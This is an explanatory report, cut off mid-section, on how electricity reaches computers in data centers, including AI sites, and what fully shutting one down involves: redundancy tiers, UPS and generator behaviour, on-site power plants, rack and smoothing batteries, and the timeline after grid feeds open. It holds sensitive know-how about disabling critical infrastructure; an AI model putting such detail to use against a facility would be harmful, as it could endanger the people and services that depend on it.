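# How data centers are powered and how to shut one down

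## How electricity reaches the computers in a data center

A data center is a building, or a campus of several buildings, that houses computers and supplies them with electricity and cooling. The computers sit in metal cabinets called racks, which stand in rooms called data halls. Most of the machinery outside the halls either brings power in or carries heat away. Companies use data centers to store records, run websites and other online services, and train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. According to *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (Mohammadi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a traditional site draws under 30 megawatts (MW), while AI sites can draw hundreds of megawatts or even a gigawatt (1,000 MW). The average American home draws about 1.2 kilowatts, according to *Datacenter Anatomy Part 1* (Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball, 2024), so 100 MW would supply about 80,000 homes.

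Servers, storage and network equipment use most of this power. Engineers call their share the IT load. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the energy the whole facility uses divided by the energy its IT equipment uses. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a PUE of 1.1 to 1.2, at which a site with 100 MW of IT load draws 110 to 120 MW. The other 10 to 20 MW goes to cooling, lighting and electrical losses.

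Even a short power interruption can stop a server and corrupt its data. Operators therefore add batteries, engines and duplicate wiring so that no single failure cuts the supply. These additions also make a site harder to turn off, because somebody has to disconnect each extra power source and route.

### From the transmission line to the chip

The power lost in a wire rises with the square of the current, and a higher voltage delivers the same power with less current. Designers therefore keep the voltage high until the electricity is close to the computers and bring it down in steps.

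Sites that draw more than 100 MW generally connect to the transmission network, at 115,000 volts (115 kV) or more. The line ends at a switching station or substation, where circuit breakers can cut the site off from the grid. A circuit breaker is a switch that can interrupt a large current, on command or automatically when a fault drives the current too high. Transformers in an on-site substation then step the supply down to medium voltage. *Scalable Reference Electrical Architectures for Modern Data Centers* (Challa, Zhou and Jhala, 2026) lists common choices from 12.47 to 34.5 kV. The paper, from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, describes a design not tied to any manufacturer.

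Medium-voltage switchgear, a row of steel cabinets containing breakers and meters, splits the supply into separate cables called feeders. In the Argonne design, each feeder serves one "power pod", a repeatable block with its own transformer, generator, batteries and distribution equipment. Staff can therefore isolate one pod for repair while the others keep running.

The pod's transformer lowers the voltage again. Ontiveros and colleagues gave 415 volts as a common American value in 2024, but Mohammadi and colleagues give 480 volts for this stage, as does *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026). The transformer feeds a low-voltage switchboard, which can also draw power from a diesel generator. An automatic transfer switch connects the board to whichever source is live. A pair of breakers can replace this switch. The *NorthTown Backup Generating Facility SPPE Application* (DayZenLLC,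 2025), filed with California's energy regulator for a proposed data center in San José, describes two breakers with an interlock that lets only one close at a time, so the grid and the generator never feed the board together.

From the switchboard, one branch supplies the cooling machinery, and the other supplies the computers through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS). After the UPS, power distribution units or overhead metal bars called busways divide the supply among rows and racks, and both have their own breakers. Each rack also contains a smaller distribution unit, and *Toward Next-Generation AI Data Centers* (2026) lists fuses and circuit breakers among its parts. Power supply units in the rack convert the building's alternating current to direct current, conventionally at 48 volts. Converters on the circuit boards then reduce that to about 12 volts and finally to the processor's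 voltage, which *EasyRider* (2026) gives as 0.8 to 1.2 volts.

A breaker can open at nearly every one of these steps, but the effect on the computers differs a great deal.

| Where the breaker opens | Typical voltage | What loses its normal supply | What can still feed the computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching station or on-site substation | 115 kV or more | All or part of the site | Another utility feed, generators, UPS batteries |
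| Medium-voltage switchgear | 12.47–34.5 kV | One pod | The pod's generator and UPS batteries |
| Low-voltage switchboard, transformer side | 480 V | One pod | The pod's generator and UPS batteries |
| Distribution unit or busway, after the UPS | 480 V or slightly less | Some racks, on one of two paths | The second path |
| Distribution unit inside the rack | 480 V or slightly less | One side of one rack | The other side of the rack |

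If a breaker opens on the grid side of the UPS, the computers keep running on power from another source. If one opens on the computer side, they lose one of their two power paths.

Racks that use more power are changing the last part of the route. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* gives 10 kilowatts as a common figure for a rack outside AI, whereas Mughees and colleagues report 190 to 230 kilowatts for Nvidia's recent Vera Rubin NVL72. Song and colleagues point out that a one-megawatt rack would need about 20,000 amperes at 48 volts. Manufacturers are therefore moving to direct current at 800 volts. Some designs also put batteries in the racks, which matters for shutdown because opening the building's breakers does not disconnect those batteries from the computers.

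### Batteries for minutes, engines for days

A UPS has a rectifier, which turns alternating current into direct current and keeps a battery charged, and an inverter, which turns direct current back into alternating current for the computers. In online operation, all the power always passes through the rectifier and the inverter. When the supply fails, the inverter draws on the battery instead, and the output continues without a gap. In standby operation, the power normally bypasses the rectifier and inverter, and the inverter takes over only after a disturbance. Standby operation wastes less power. Mughees and colleagues put the loss in an online UPS at 2 to 4 percent, while Ontiveros and colleagues report less than 1 percent for modern units in standby, with a delay of a few milliseconds in the transfer.

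The remaining part is the static bypass, an electronic switch that connects the computers straight to the incoming supply if the UPS develops a fault or is overloaded. The NorthTown application also includes a manual bypass that lets technicians isolate the whole UPS for repair while the servers keep running. Switching off a UPS therefore does not necessarily switch off the computers it protects.

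A UPS battery supplies power immediately and keeps the servers running until a diesel engine takes over. The engine takes from several seconds to about a minute to start and accept load, and a server cannot run through a gap that long. Each UPS planned for NorthTown can deliver 2 MW for at least five minutes, or about 170 kilowatt-hours. At that load, the computers would use 48,000 kilowatt-hours in a day, nearly 290 times as much, so longer outages require the engines. The site's diesel would last more than a day at full load.

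The UPS also means the generators run a good deal less. At the Walsh data center, an 80 MW site in California, the UPS keeps the computers running through periods of poor power quality without any generator starting, according to the California Energy Commission. Sites may not always need both a UPS and generators. Mohammadi and colleagues expect that larger batteries could replace separate backup generation in some cases, and some large AI sites already leave out part of the usual equipment.

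### Spare machines and second cords

Engineers describe spare capacity with the letter N, the number of machines needed to carry the load. If a data hall needs four generators, an N design has four, and the failure of one leaves it short. An N+1 design has five, so it can still carry the full load when one generator fails or is out for maintenance, but not when both happen at once. A 2N design has eight, in two groups of four, and either group can carry the full load.

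The spares normally share the load with the other machines. At NorthTown each hall would have five generators for a load that four can carry, and in an outage all five would start and run at about 80 percent of their rating. If one failed, the other four would run at full output. In a 2N arrangement each machine runs at half load or less, which is expensive, so designers tend to keep 2N for the equipment closest to the computers. *Mitigating Data Centers Load Risks and Enabling Grid Support Functions* (2026) describes a common mix of N+1 for transformers and generators and 2N for the UPS and distribution.

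Duplicate components help only if they are independent along the whole power path. Two UPS units behind one transformer both lose their normal supply when that transformer fails. Challa and colleagues warn against judging a site's redundancy from a single duplicated component.

The duplication ends at the server, which has two power cords. One connects to a distribution path called the A side and the other to a separate B side, each with its own UPS. The server normally draws about half its power from each side, and if one side fails, its power supplies draw everything from the other. If the A side failed, a rack that uses 100 kilowatts would go from drawing 50 on each side to drawing all 100 from the B side, and its programs would keep running without interruption. Each side must therefore be able to carry the whole load, which is why the design counts as 2N. For the same reason, opening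 only the A-side breakers leaves the servers running on the B side.

### Cooling

Nearly all the electricity that enters a computer leaves it as heat. A rack that gives off 100 kilowatts could warm 100 liters of water by about 14°C every minute. Processors slow down as they approach their temperature limit and switch off if they pass it, so the computers in a data hall shut down soon after the cooling fails, even if they still have power.

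Fans and air conditioners are enough to cool ordinary racks, but AI racks need liquid cooling. A pump drives coolant through metal plates on the chips, and a heat exchanger passes the heat from the coolant to a separate loop of water. The water flows to a chiller, which works like a large refrigerator. The chiller may send the heat to a cooling tower, where evaporating water removes it, or it may blow outside air over its own coils. Many sites combine liquid and air cooling. NorthTown's designers, for example, expect liquid to remove about 80 percent of the heat from the racks and air to remove the rest.

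Song and colleagues estimate that cooling can take 10 to 20 percent of a data center's power. Cooling also needs backup power, though usually of a different kind. At NorthTown, the generators would supply both the computers and the cooling plant, but the UPS would supply only the computers. If the grid failed, the chillers would stop for the seconds it took the generators to take over, while the servers kept producing heat. Another Californian site, CA3 in Santa Clara, has forty generators for the data center load and four more that, according to the California Energy Commission, support redundant cooling equipment, among other equipment.

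### An example site

The rest of this report uses an invented data center as its example, because real sites differ too much for any one to be standard, and publishing a worked shutdown of a named site would be unwise. The example site has 100 MW of IT load and draws 120 MW in total. It has two buildings, each with five data halls, and each hall has 10 MW of IT load. Two utility feeds bring in grid power. Forty 3 MW generators can carry the full 120 MW, which works out to four per hall, and there are four spares. The batteries can supply the IT load for five minutes, and the tanks hold enough fuel for 48 hours.

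| | Example site | DayZenLLC's NorthTown plan | Design by Challa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT load | 100 MW | 72 MW | 100 MW |
| Data halls | Ten of 10 MW, in two buildings | Eight of 9 MW, in two buildings | Seven, of up to 15 MW |
| Grid connection | Two utility feeds | Two main transformers, either one sufficient | Four main transformer sets, one of them spare |
| Main generators | 44 of 3 MW, four spare | 40 of 3 MW, eight spare | 40, before any spares |
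| Battery | Five minutes | At least five minutes | Not specified |
| Fuel | 48 hours | More than 24 hours | Not specified |

NorthTown is still a proposal, but the California Energy Commission's *Notice of Preparation of a Draft Environmental Impact Report* (2026) repeats its main figures: 97.3 MW of maximum demand, forty 3 MW generators and about 234,000 gallons of diesel. The example's halls are close in size to NorthTown's and to the 9.6 MW halls that Ontiveros and colleagues infer for a Microsoft site with five halls per building.

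The example is a little atypical. Its ratio of total to IT load, 1.2, matches the yearly average expected at NorthTown, but NorthTown's plant has to cope with the hottest day in twenty years, when the ratio would be about 1.35. At that ratio, the example's total load would be 135 MW, slightly more than all 44 generators could supply. The example therefore represents a site with efficient cooling or a mild climate.

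It is also short of spare generators, with an installed capacity 10 percent above its load. At NorthTown the margin for the main generators is 23 percent. The California Energy Commission's *CA3 Backup Generating Facility Draft Environmental Impact Report* (2022) lists forty data center generators of 2.75 MW for a 96 MW load, a margin of about 15 percent. The Commission's figures for Great Oaks South are thirty-six units of 3.25 MW for 99 MW, or 18 percent. CEQAnet, the state's register of environmental reviews, lists thirty-two 3 MW units for 72 MW at the Bowers data center, or 33 percent. All of these are Californian projects below 100 MW, the ceiling for an exemption from full state licensing, so they are a narrow sample.

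The fuel figure is at the high end of the usual range, which Ontiveros and colleagues give as 24 to 48 hours. NorthTown promises only 24 hours. At NorthTown's ratio of fuel to output, running for 48 hours at 120 MW would take up to 580,000 gallons of diesel.

By the Argonne ratios, a site of this size would have 40 medium-voltage transformers, 40 transfer switches, 160 UPS modules and 480 power distribution units. Shutting the site down would mean opening or stopping equipment spread across two buildings and their yards.

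### Four meanings of "off"

People say that a data center is "off" when they mean quite different things, and the differences are large in both power and permanence.

The mildest meaning is that the jobs have stopped but the servers are still on, and a new command could start the work again almost at once. Mughees and colleagues report that an AI facility idles at 20 to 25 percent of full power when its processors pause during training. At the example site, that would be roughly 24 to 30 MW.

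Shutting down a server closes its operating system and stops its processors, but the racks still have power. In most servers, a small management controller stays on so that staff can restart the machine over the network without entering the building. The UPS and much of the cooling plant may also still be running.

When a room is disconnected, no power reaches its racks because the breakers on both the A side and the B side are open. If the racks contain batteries, those have to disconnect as well. At the example site, disconnecting one hall removes at most 12 MW and leaves nine halls working. The room stays without power only while the breakers are open, because the UPS units outside it still have charged batteries and the generators can still start.

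A site is de-energized when its equipment is disconnected from every source of electricity and has no voltage remaining on it. At the example site, this means both utility feeds are open, all 44 generators have stopped and cannot restart by themselves, and every battery is isolated from the circuits around it. Even when isolated, a charged battery keeps a voltage at its terminals, so workers still have to treat it as live.

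If the batteries and generators work as designed, disconnecting the two utility feeds produces none of these states. The site stops drawing power from the grid, but its computers keep running their jobs.

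## Redundancy ratings and what large AI sites actually build

To turn a data center off, staff first need a list of all its power sources. At the example site, these are two utility feeds, 44 generators and the UPS batteries. At an unfamiliar site, a redundancy rating can supply part of the list. The best-known ratings are the four Tiers of Uptime Institute, a company that advises data center owners and certifies their sites.

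### The four Tiers

Uptime Institute's *Tier Standard* separates the Tiers by how much spare equipment a site has and by how many distribution paths serve the computers.

A Tier I site has a UPS, a generator and its own cooling but no spares, and it has to shut down completely for maintenance. Tier II adds spare components, such as an extra generator or UPS module, but they all feed the computers through a single path, so work on that path still stops the site. At a Tier III site, staff can take any component or path out of service for planned work while the computers keep running, but an equipment failure or a mistake can still cause an outage. A Tier IV site also keeps running through any single equipment failure.

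The table combines the descriptions in Uptime Institute's *Tier Certification* with a summary of the standard that Siemens reproduces.

| Tier | Capacity components | Paths from the power source to the UPS | Paths from the UPS to the computers | Maintenance without shutdown | Survival of a single fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | N | One | One | No | No |
| II | N+1 | One | One | Spare components only | Some component failures, no path failures |
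| III | N+1 | One active, one alternate | Two, both active | Yes | Not guaranteed |
| IV | N after any failure | Two, both active | Two, both active | Yes | Yes |

The alternate path in Tier III is complete but may carry no current until it is needed. Only the part before the UPS may be idle, according to Traver (2020), an Uptime vice president, in *Mission Related*. Both paths must be live after the UPS.

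Meeting "N after any failure" can require more than one spare. Suppose a hall needs four generators and each switchboard connects two. If one switchboard fails, two generators are lost, so the hall needs six to have four left. Tier IV also requires uninterrupted cooling and walls or other barriers between the duplicate systems.

The grid connection does not count toward any Tier. According to the trade publication DatacenterDynamics, only permanent on-site equipment qualifies, because the owner has no control over the utility. Uptime Institute's *Tier Requirements for Power* calls on-site generation the only reliable source of power. Traver treats the loss of utility power as an expected event and adds that generators at Tier III and IV sites must be able to carry the design load with no limit on running hours.

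A site's Tier therefore doesn't show how many utility feeds it has. A Tier IV site could have several, one or none. The rating also doesn't cover any temporary generators the owner has brought in.

### How many paths to open

Uptime wrote the Tiers to help people keep computers on, but the requirements also determine how many power paths to open in a shutdown. In a Tier I or II site, one path feeds each group of computers, so opening it between the UPS and the computers cuts them off. Tier II's spare UPS modules don't change this, because they feed the same path.

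In a Tier III or IV site, staff have to open two paths after the UPS. The procedure for also removing power from the equipment before the UPS depends on the Tier. At Tier III, one path normally carries the current, and staff have to make sure the alternate cannot take over. At Tier IV, both paths are live from the source, in separate compartments, and the controls respond to a failure automatically. An operator who opens one breaker should expect the rest of the system to pick up the load.

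These counts apply to each group of computers, not to the whole site. The example site resembles Tier III, with spare generators and two cords on every server. It has ten halls, so staff would have to open at least 20 paths after the UPS to cut power to all the computers.

A higher Tier makes it easier to de-energize one piece of equipment. Traver notes that Tier III maintenance calls for "dead lugs", meaning terminals with no voltage, so the design must include a way to isolate every panel and switchboard. Matt Stansberry of Uptime told DatacenterDynamics that this spares staff from dangerous work on live equipment.

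Traver's list of exceptions to Tier IV includes emergency power-off activations, some fire-suppression discharges and sabotage, any of which may stop the computers even at a site that meets the standard.

### Certificates and percentages

Uptime reserves the right to certify sites against its Tiers and issues three kinds of certificate. For the design certificate, its consultants review every design document. For the constructed-facility certificate, they visit the finished site, compare the equipment with the drawings and watch a series of tests, ending with a complete "pull the plug" test (Uptime Institute, 2021). The third covers operations, including staffing, training and maintenance.

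The constructed-facility certificate is a much more reliable guide to a site's power sources than the design certificate. Uptime reports that builders execute more than 85 percent of designs incorrectly. Uptime sells the inspections that find these errors, so it has an interest in a high figure, but even a much lower one would make drawings unreliable. The design certificate also expires after two years. DatacenterDynamics reports that many owners build to a Tier without seeking any certificate, so "Tier III" in a brochure may be the owner's judgment.

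Many descriptions of the Tiers also attach an uptime percentage to each. HPE's *Data Center Tiers*, for example, gives 99.671, 99.741, 99.982 and 99.995 percent for Tiers I to IV. Uptime's current standard contains no such predictions. The company removed all references to expected yearly downtime in 2009, reasoning that how staff run a site can greatly affect its availability, however good the design.

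The percentages come from *Industry Standard Tier Classifications Define Site Infrastructure Performance*, an early Uptime white paper by Turner, Seader and Brill. The paper presents them as actual availability at existing sites, so they describe how a group of data centers performed more than 20 years ago and are not requirements for new ones.

Two of the four figures also fit poorly with the rest of the paper. For Tier II, the text gives 99.741 percent but a table gives 99.749, and only 99.749 matches the 22 hours of yearly downtime listed beside it. HPE repeats the 99.741 alongside the 22 hours. For Tier IV, Turner and colleagues assume one outage in five years, caused by a fire alarm or an emergency power-off. They put availability in the year of the outage at 99.954 percent, or about four hours of downtime. Averaged over five years, that is 99.991 percent rather than the paper's 99.995.

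### TIA-942 ratings

The Telecommunications Industry Association (TIA), an American trade body, has a second rating system. Its TIA-942 standard has four ratings, Rated-1 to Rated-4, which TIA (2024) defines in terms very close to Uptime's. Rated-1 and Rated-2 sites have one distribution path to the computers, while Rated-3 and Rated-4 sites have redundant paths, so the counts for shutdown are much the same as under Uptime's ratings.

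The standards differ mainly in scope and method. Uptime states the result a site must achieve and leaves the means to the designer. TIA-942 sets minimum requirements and guidelines, and covers cabling, architecture, fire protection and physical security as well as power and cooling. For example, a site with Tier III power could miss Rated-3 because of its security. Third parties certify sites against TIA-942, whereas Uptime certifies sites itself.

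Older documents can confuse Uptime's Tiers with TIA-942's levels, because TIA-942 once called its levels "Tiers" too. TIA (2014) announced an agreement with Uptime to remove the word from the standard. TIA (2026) is preparing an addendum for AI data centers, due in mid-2027, that will cover cabling, liquid cooling and electrical systems.

Large AI sites already depart from both systems. Some leave out backup for most of their computers, and others build entire power plants.

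### Fairwater Atlanta: less backup than Tier I

Microsoft's Fairwater site near Atlanta has an estimated 636 MW of IT power, more than six times the example site, according to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* (2026). Most of it goes to graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do the bulk of AI computation. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* says the site can do without on-site generation, UPS systems and dual-corded distribution "for the GPU fleet". The power supply for those GPUs would not meet even Uptime's definition of Tier I, which includes a UPS and a generator.

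Microsoft relies on the grid instead. It chose the location for its resilient utility supply and describes the site as capable of "4×9 availability at 3×9 cost". Four nines means 99.99 percent, or at most 53 minutes of downtime a year, and three nines means 99.9 percent, or almost nine hours. The American grid has averaged 99.93 percent over the last ten years, according to *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025). That is about six hours of downtime a year, so Microsoft is counting on a supply with about a seventh of the average downtime. Its figure is the site's stated capability, not its measured performance.

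Training can tolerate an occasional power failure because the software regularly saves its progress as a checkpoint and can restart from the latest one. If it saves every half hour, a power failure sets training back by at most half an hour, plus the time it takes to restart the machines.

Large training jobs need this protection even when the power never fails. *Dark Gigawatts*, by the infrastructure risk analysis firm Occam Edge, cites Meta's training of Llama 3. The job ran on 16,384 GPUs and was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. Routine hardware and software faults caused nearly all the interruptions, and automatic recovery kept effective training time above 90 percent. Restarting a whole site after a blackout probably takes longer than replacing one faulty server, but a few blackouts a year would add little to the total.

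A bank cannot recover in this way. Nobody outside the company notices if a training job repeats half an hour of calculation, but if a bank's computers lose half an hour of payments, customers and other banks may already have acted on them, and staff have to work out which ones went through. Chatbots and other services that answer users fall in between, because users notice an outage at once but a company with spare capacity can send their requests to another site. Microsoft built Fairwater for several kinds of AI work and linked it to its other data centers, so its tolerance for outages probably depends on both checkpoints and other sites.

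Microsoft limits its statement to the GPUs, which suggests that other equipment still has backup. Storage is the most likely to have it, since it holds the checkpoints that limit how much work an interruption loses. The network equipment probably has backup too, because staff need it to monitor the site and restart the machines remotely. There is less reason to back up the cooling, because the GPUs stop producing heat when they lose power. The site would need only enough cooling for the equipment that stays on.

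Disconnecting Fairwater's grid supply should therefore stop the GPUs almost immediately, without the need to disconnect 20 or more paths as at the example site. Parts of the site might still be energized, because smaller UPS units and generators may be feeding the storage and network. Microsoft also mentions an on-site energy storage system that smooths changes in power demand.

### Sites with their own power plants

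Other developers have instead put a power plant on the site, mostly because a grid connection can take years. In *Bypassing the Grid*, Thomas, who heads Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy and data center projects, counted 59 American data centers that plan to generate their own power, about 90 GW in total. Only about 2 GW, at four projects, was operating in mid-2026, and some 60 percent of the total existed only as announcements or early plans. The research firm BloombergNEF found a similar gap worldwide, with 2 GW of on-site gas generation in operation and about 114 GW in planning, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026).

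Occam Edge uses a narrower definition, counting only projects where on-site power is the primary supply. It finds 12, with about 10.6 GW of announced capacity. This count is more useful for shutdown because the generators at these sites run all the time, so disconnecting the utility feed, if there is one, may not interrupt the computers.

Most of the plants run on natural gas and use one of three kinds of machine. Gas turbines, some adapted from jet engines, typically produce 5 to 60 MW each. Reciprocating engines, which work like much larger car engines, produce 3 to 20 MW. Fuel cells make electricity from gas through a chemical reaction, without burning it. The leading manufacturer, Bloom Energy, sells them in 325 kW units. Oracle's planned Project Jupiter campus in New Mexico would use fuel cells for about 2.5 GW, or more than 7,500 units of that size.

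Designers add spare machines here too. Pandey and colleagues describe a 200 MW site with 26 engines of 11 MW, of which 23 normally run at about 80 percent of their rating. Nineteen engines could carry the load, so an operator could stop seven and the computers would still have full power. A standby engine can go from cold to full output in about ten minutes.

A gas plant may have its own backup. A developer called Nexus has applied to install 613 MW of gas engines and 152 MW of diesel backup at one site. By contrast, Pandey and colleagues report that xAI's site in Memphis and the OpenAI campus in Abilene, Texas, went without diesel generators. The developers planned to use gas turbines as the main supply at first and keep them as backup once the grid connection arrived. Memphis has since connected to the grid, so a 2024 list of its power sources would now be wrong.

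Two reported outages show how much the extra layer can matter. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* describes an off-grid site in Virginia whose turbines went offline for 24 hours. The site kept running on diesel generators, though neighbors complained about the noise and fumes. At Abilene, problems with power and cooling equipment reportedly took the site offline for days at a time.

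The lack of diesel may have made things worse at Abilene, but diesel would not have helped with a cooling fault, and the report does not separate the two causes. Occam Edge found no outage of an entire campus in the public record, though it warns that operators rarely publish such information. *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (Malik, 2026) cites a person involved in financing data centers who put uptime at some of them closer to 80 percent. That would mean 73 days offline a year, but it is one unnamed person's estimate.

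Permits are a useful but incomplete guide to these plants. Thomas used air-quality permits to identify turbine models and capacities that press releases left out. But at xAI's Colossus 2, Occam Edge found that the permit covered 41 permanent turbines totaling 1.24 GW, while the site was running on 60 rented turbines totaling 1.445 GW. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* used satellite images to count nearly 60 turbines across both Colossus sites combined. The fleet was growing during 2026, which may explain some of the difference between the two counts.

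The data center's operator may not run the power plant. Companies such as VoltaGrid sell electricity as a service and own, operate and maintain the engines. Meta's plants in Ohio are a joint project with the energy company Williams. Shutting down the generators at such a site takes the cooperation of a second company.

### Batteries that smooth out training

AI sites also have batteries that mainly smooth swings in power demand rather than provide backup. During training, thousands of GPUs calculate at the same time and then pause to exchange results, so the site's power demand repeatedly rises and falls. In *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI*, Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues (2026) recorded changes of up to 193.7 MW per second for a 40 MW cluster. At that rate, the cluster could drop from full power to zero in about a fifth of a second.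 They give the limit for a large modern gas turbine as 0.5 MW per second, so it would need 80 seconds to make the same change.

Operators can fill the pauses with meaningless calculations, but this wastes electricity. They can instead store energy when demand falls and release it when demand rises, using equipment in the rack, elsewhere in the building or in the yard.

Nvidia's newest racks contain capacitors, which store a small amount of energy and release it very quickly. In one test, they helped cut the rack's peak demand by up to 30 percent, according to Occam Edge. Jensen and colleagues built a prototype that puts a battery in the rack and uses a converter to charge or discharge it to counter each change in demand, so the load on the supply outside the rack changes only gradually. The prototype can handle 10 kilowatts, about a tenth of what a 100-kilowatt rack would need.

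Jensen and colleagues did not design the battery as a backup supply. Its size and controls determine whether it would keep the computers running after the building's breakers open. Either way, it stays charged on the computer side of those breakers, so staff have to isolate it separately in every rack.

Batteries in the yard store far more energy than the example site's UPS batteries, which last five minutes. xAI uses Tesla Megapacks, which are about the size of shipping containers. Large batteries of this kind typically last two to four hours, according to Pandey and colleagues. In *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*, Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026) modeled battery systems that can each deliver 60 MW for four hours, enough to power half the example site.

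Some of these batteries have grid-forming inverters, which set the voltage and frequency themselves instead of following another source. Such a battery can keep a site running after the grid and the turbines have disconnected, if it has enough capacity and its controls allow it. An operator who assumed that a "smoothing" battery would shut off when the grid disconnected could find the site still live hours later.

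Flywheels do a similar job for a much shorter time. When the supply falters, a heavy spinning wheel drives a generator for 5 to 30 seconds. Sites may also have synchronous condensers, which are large spinning machines that steady the voltage. Both keep spinning after their supply is disconnected, and can keep the circuit live until they slow down or staff disconnect them.

Malik reports that some data centers have had to replace smoothing batteries within months or even weeks because of the strain on them, so an inventory from the previous year may list the wrong number or type of batteries.

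### Direct current at 800 volts

Moving to 800-volt direct current changes where batteries connect. At that voltage, a one-megawatt rack draws about 1,250 amperes instead of 20,000. The direct-current design that Newkirk and colleagues modeled runs one conductor at 400 volts above ground and the other at 400 volts below, so there are 800 volts between them.

With 800-volt distribution, a battery can feed the racks directly or through a simple converter, without the inverter that a conventional UPS needs. Newkirk and colleagues note that batteries may be in a central location, in cabinets beside the racks, inside the racks or inside the servers, and that a site may combine these arrangements.

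Disconnecting the alternating-current supply to such a hall may therefore leave the direct-current conductors live, because any battery still connected to them can maintain the voltage. The operator has to disconnect both conductors from every battery, since either one is dangerous on its own.

Direct current also needs specially made breakers. Alternating current at 60 hertz falls to zero 120 times a second, which helps a breaker put out the arc that forms as its contacts separate, but direct current doesn't have these regular zero points. Newkirk and colleagues divide a 30 MW hall into blocks of about 2 MW, partly to keep short-circuit current within what the available direct-current protection can interrupt. Each block has some battery capacity of its own. At that block size, the example site would have about 50 blocks, and staff would have to isolate the battery in each.

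### A checklist of sources for an unknown site

The best document on a site's power system is its single-line diagram, a simplified drawing of every power source, breaker and connection. Operators usually keep it private. The utility may have some of this information. Dominion, which serves much of Virginia, asks data centers how long their batteries and backup generators can carry the load and whether the site can run apart from the grid. Air permits list engines and turbines but not batteries. Since builders depart from drawings and operators bring in rented equipment, somebody also has to walk the site and compare what is there with the records.

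| Source | Where to look | What is easy to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Utility feeds | Utility connection records, single-line diagram | A separate feed for offices, pumps or a later building |
| Connections to neighboring buildings | Single-line diagram | Power that can flow in from a building that is still on |
| Backup generators | Air permits, fuel records | Small units for storage, network or cooling; temporary rentals |
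| On-site turbines, engines and fuel cells | Air permits, gas contracts, site inspection | Rented machines outside the main permit; spares on standby; a separate operating company |
| UPS batteries and flywheels | Single-line diagram, maintenance records | The static bypass; charged batteries behind an open breaker |
| Large smoothing batteries | Single-line diagram, site inspection | Grid-forming units that can supply the site alone |
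| Batteries and capacitors in or beside racks | Rack manufacturer's documents, hall inspection | Stored energy on the computer side of the building's breakers |
| Batteries on 800-volt direct-current circuits | Direct-current diagrams | Conductors that stay live after the alternating-current supply opens |
| Solar panels | Site inspection | Voltage whenever light falls on the panels |

For each entry, the operator needs to know the number of units, where each can be disconnected, whether it can start or reconnect automatically, and who controls it. The example site's list is short because it has no turbines, smoothing batteries, rack batteries or solar panels. Putting a battery in every rack would add about 1,000 entries, assuming 100 kilowatts per rack.

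## What happens when the grid supply is cut

The most obvious way to cut power to a data center is to open the breakers on its utility feeds. The utility can usually do this from its own control room, without anyone entering the site. At the example site, the breakers on both feeds have to open, because either feed may be able to carry the load alone. The computers then run on batteries, and after that on diesel engines. They stop only if one of these sources fails before the next takes over, or when the fuel runs out.

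### The first five minutes

A server's power supply stores enough energy to run the processors for roughly 20 milliseconds after the voltage disappears, so the UPS has to act within that time, which both online and standby units can do. At the example site, the batteries then supply the whole 100 MW of IT load for up to five minutes, using up to 8.3 megawatt-hours (MWh). The other 20 MW of load has no power yet, so most of the cooling stops.

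If the UPS units on both the A and B sides failed at this point, the servers would stop at once. The static bypass could not keep them running, because it draws on the same supply that was just cut.

The generator controls usually wait a few seconds in case the grid voltage comes back, then start the engines. Each engine has to reach its running speed, match the voltage and frequency of the engines beside it, and take on load. If this takes a full minute, the batteries will have delivered about 1.7 MWh, a fifth of the energy they hold. They can carry the load for another four minutes, which gives an engine time to try a second time to start, or a technician time to reach a stuck transfer switch and operate it by hand.

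Some designs have far less margin. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets grid reliability standards, describes the diesel rotary UPS in its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. In this design, a flywheel carries the load while a clutch connects a diesel engine to the same machine. The flywheel lasts at most half a minute, so the engine has to start on nearly the first attempt, and nobody has time to intervene.

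If no engine at the example site started, the batteries would run out after five minutes and all ten halls would stop. Heat might stop them sooner. With only 100 liters of water for each 100-kilowatt rack and no working chiller, the water would warm by about 70°C before the batteries were empty. A larger reserve of chilled water would prevent this if the pumps also had battery power.

| Time since both feeds opened | What supplies the computers | What happens if the next stage fails |
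|---|---|---|
| First few milliseconds | Energy stored in the servers' power supplies | The computers stop at once |
| Up to about a minute | UPS batteries, with most cooling stopped | The batteries run out after five minutes |
| One minute to 48 hours | Generators, which also run the cooling | The engines stop when the tanks are empty |
| After 48 hours | Generators, for as long as tankers keep arriving | The recharged batteries last five more minutes |

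### When some of the engines fail

A total failure is less likely than the failure of a few engines. The example site has 44 engines and needs 40 at full load. Suppose that each engine has a 1 percent chance of failing to start and that failures are independent. If the four spares can supply any hall, the site runs short only when five or more engines fail, which would happen about once in 13,000 outages. If each engine has a 5 percent chance of failing, the site would run short about once in 15 outages.

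The risk also depends on how the spare engines are wired. If each spare can supply only one hall, six of the ten halls have only the four engines they need, so all 24 of those engines have to start. If each has a 1 percent chance of failing to start, there is a 21 percent chance that at least one fails and leaves its hall short of power.

A hall with three working engines has 9 MW available for a load of up to 12 MW. If the load exceeds 9 MW, the engines slow down and protective relays disconnect them to prevent damage, so the hall could lose all three engines and every computer they supply. To avoid this, the controls have to disconnect some of the load first, or staff have to reduce it while the batteries still have charge.

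These calculations are probably too optimistic, because real failures often have a common cause. The engines may share a fuel supply, a control program and a maintenance contractor, and one batch of contaminated diesel could stop a whole row.

Engines also break down while running. If each broke down once per 1,000 hours, the 44 engines would have about two breakdowns in the first 48 hours, which the four spares would cover, and about seven in a week. By then, keeping the site powered would depend on how quickly mechanics could repair the engines.

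### Diesel by the tanker

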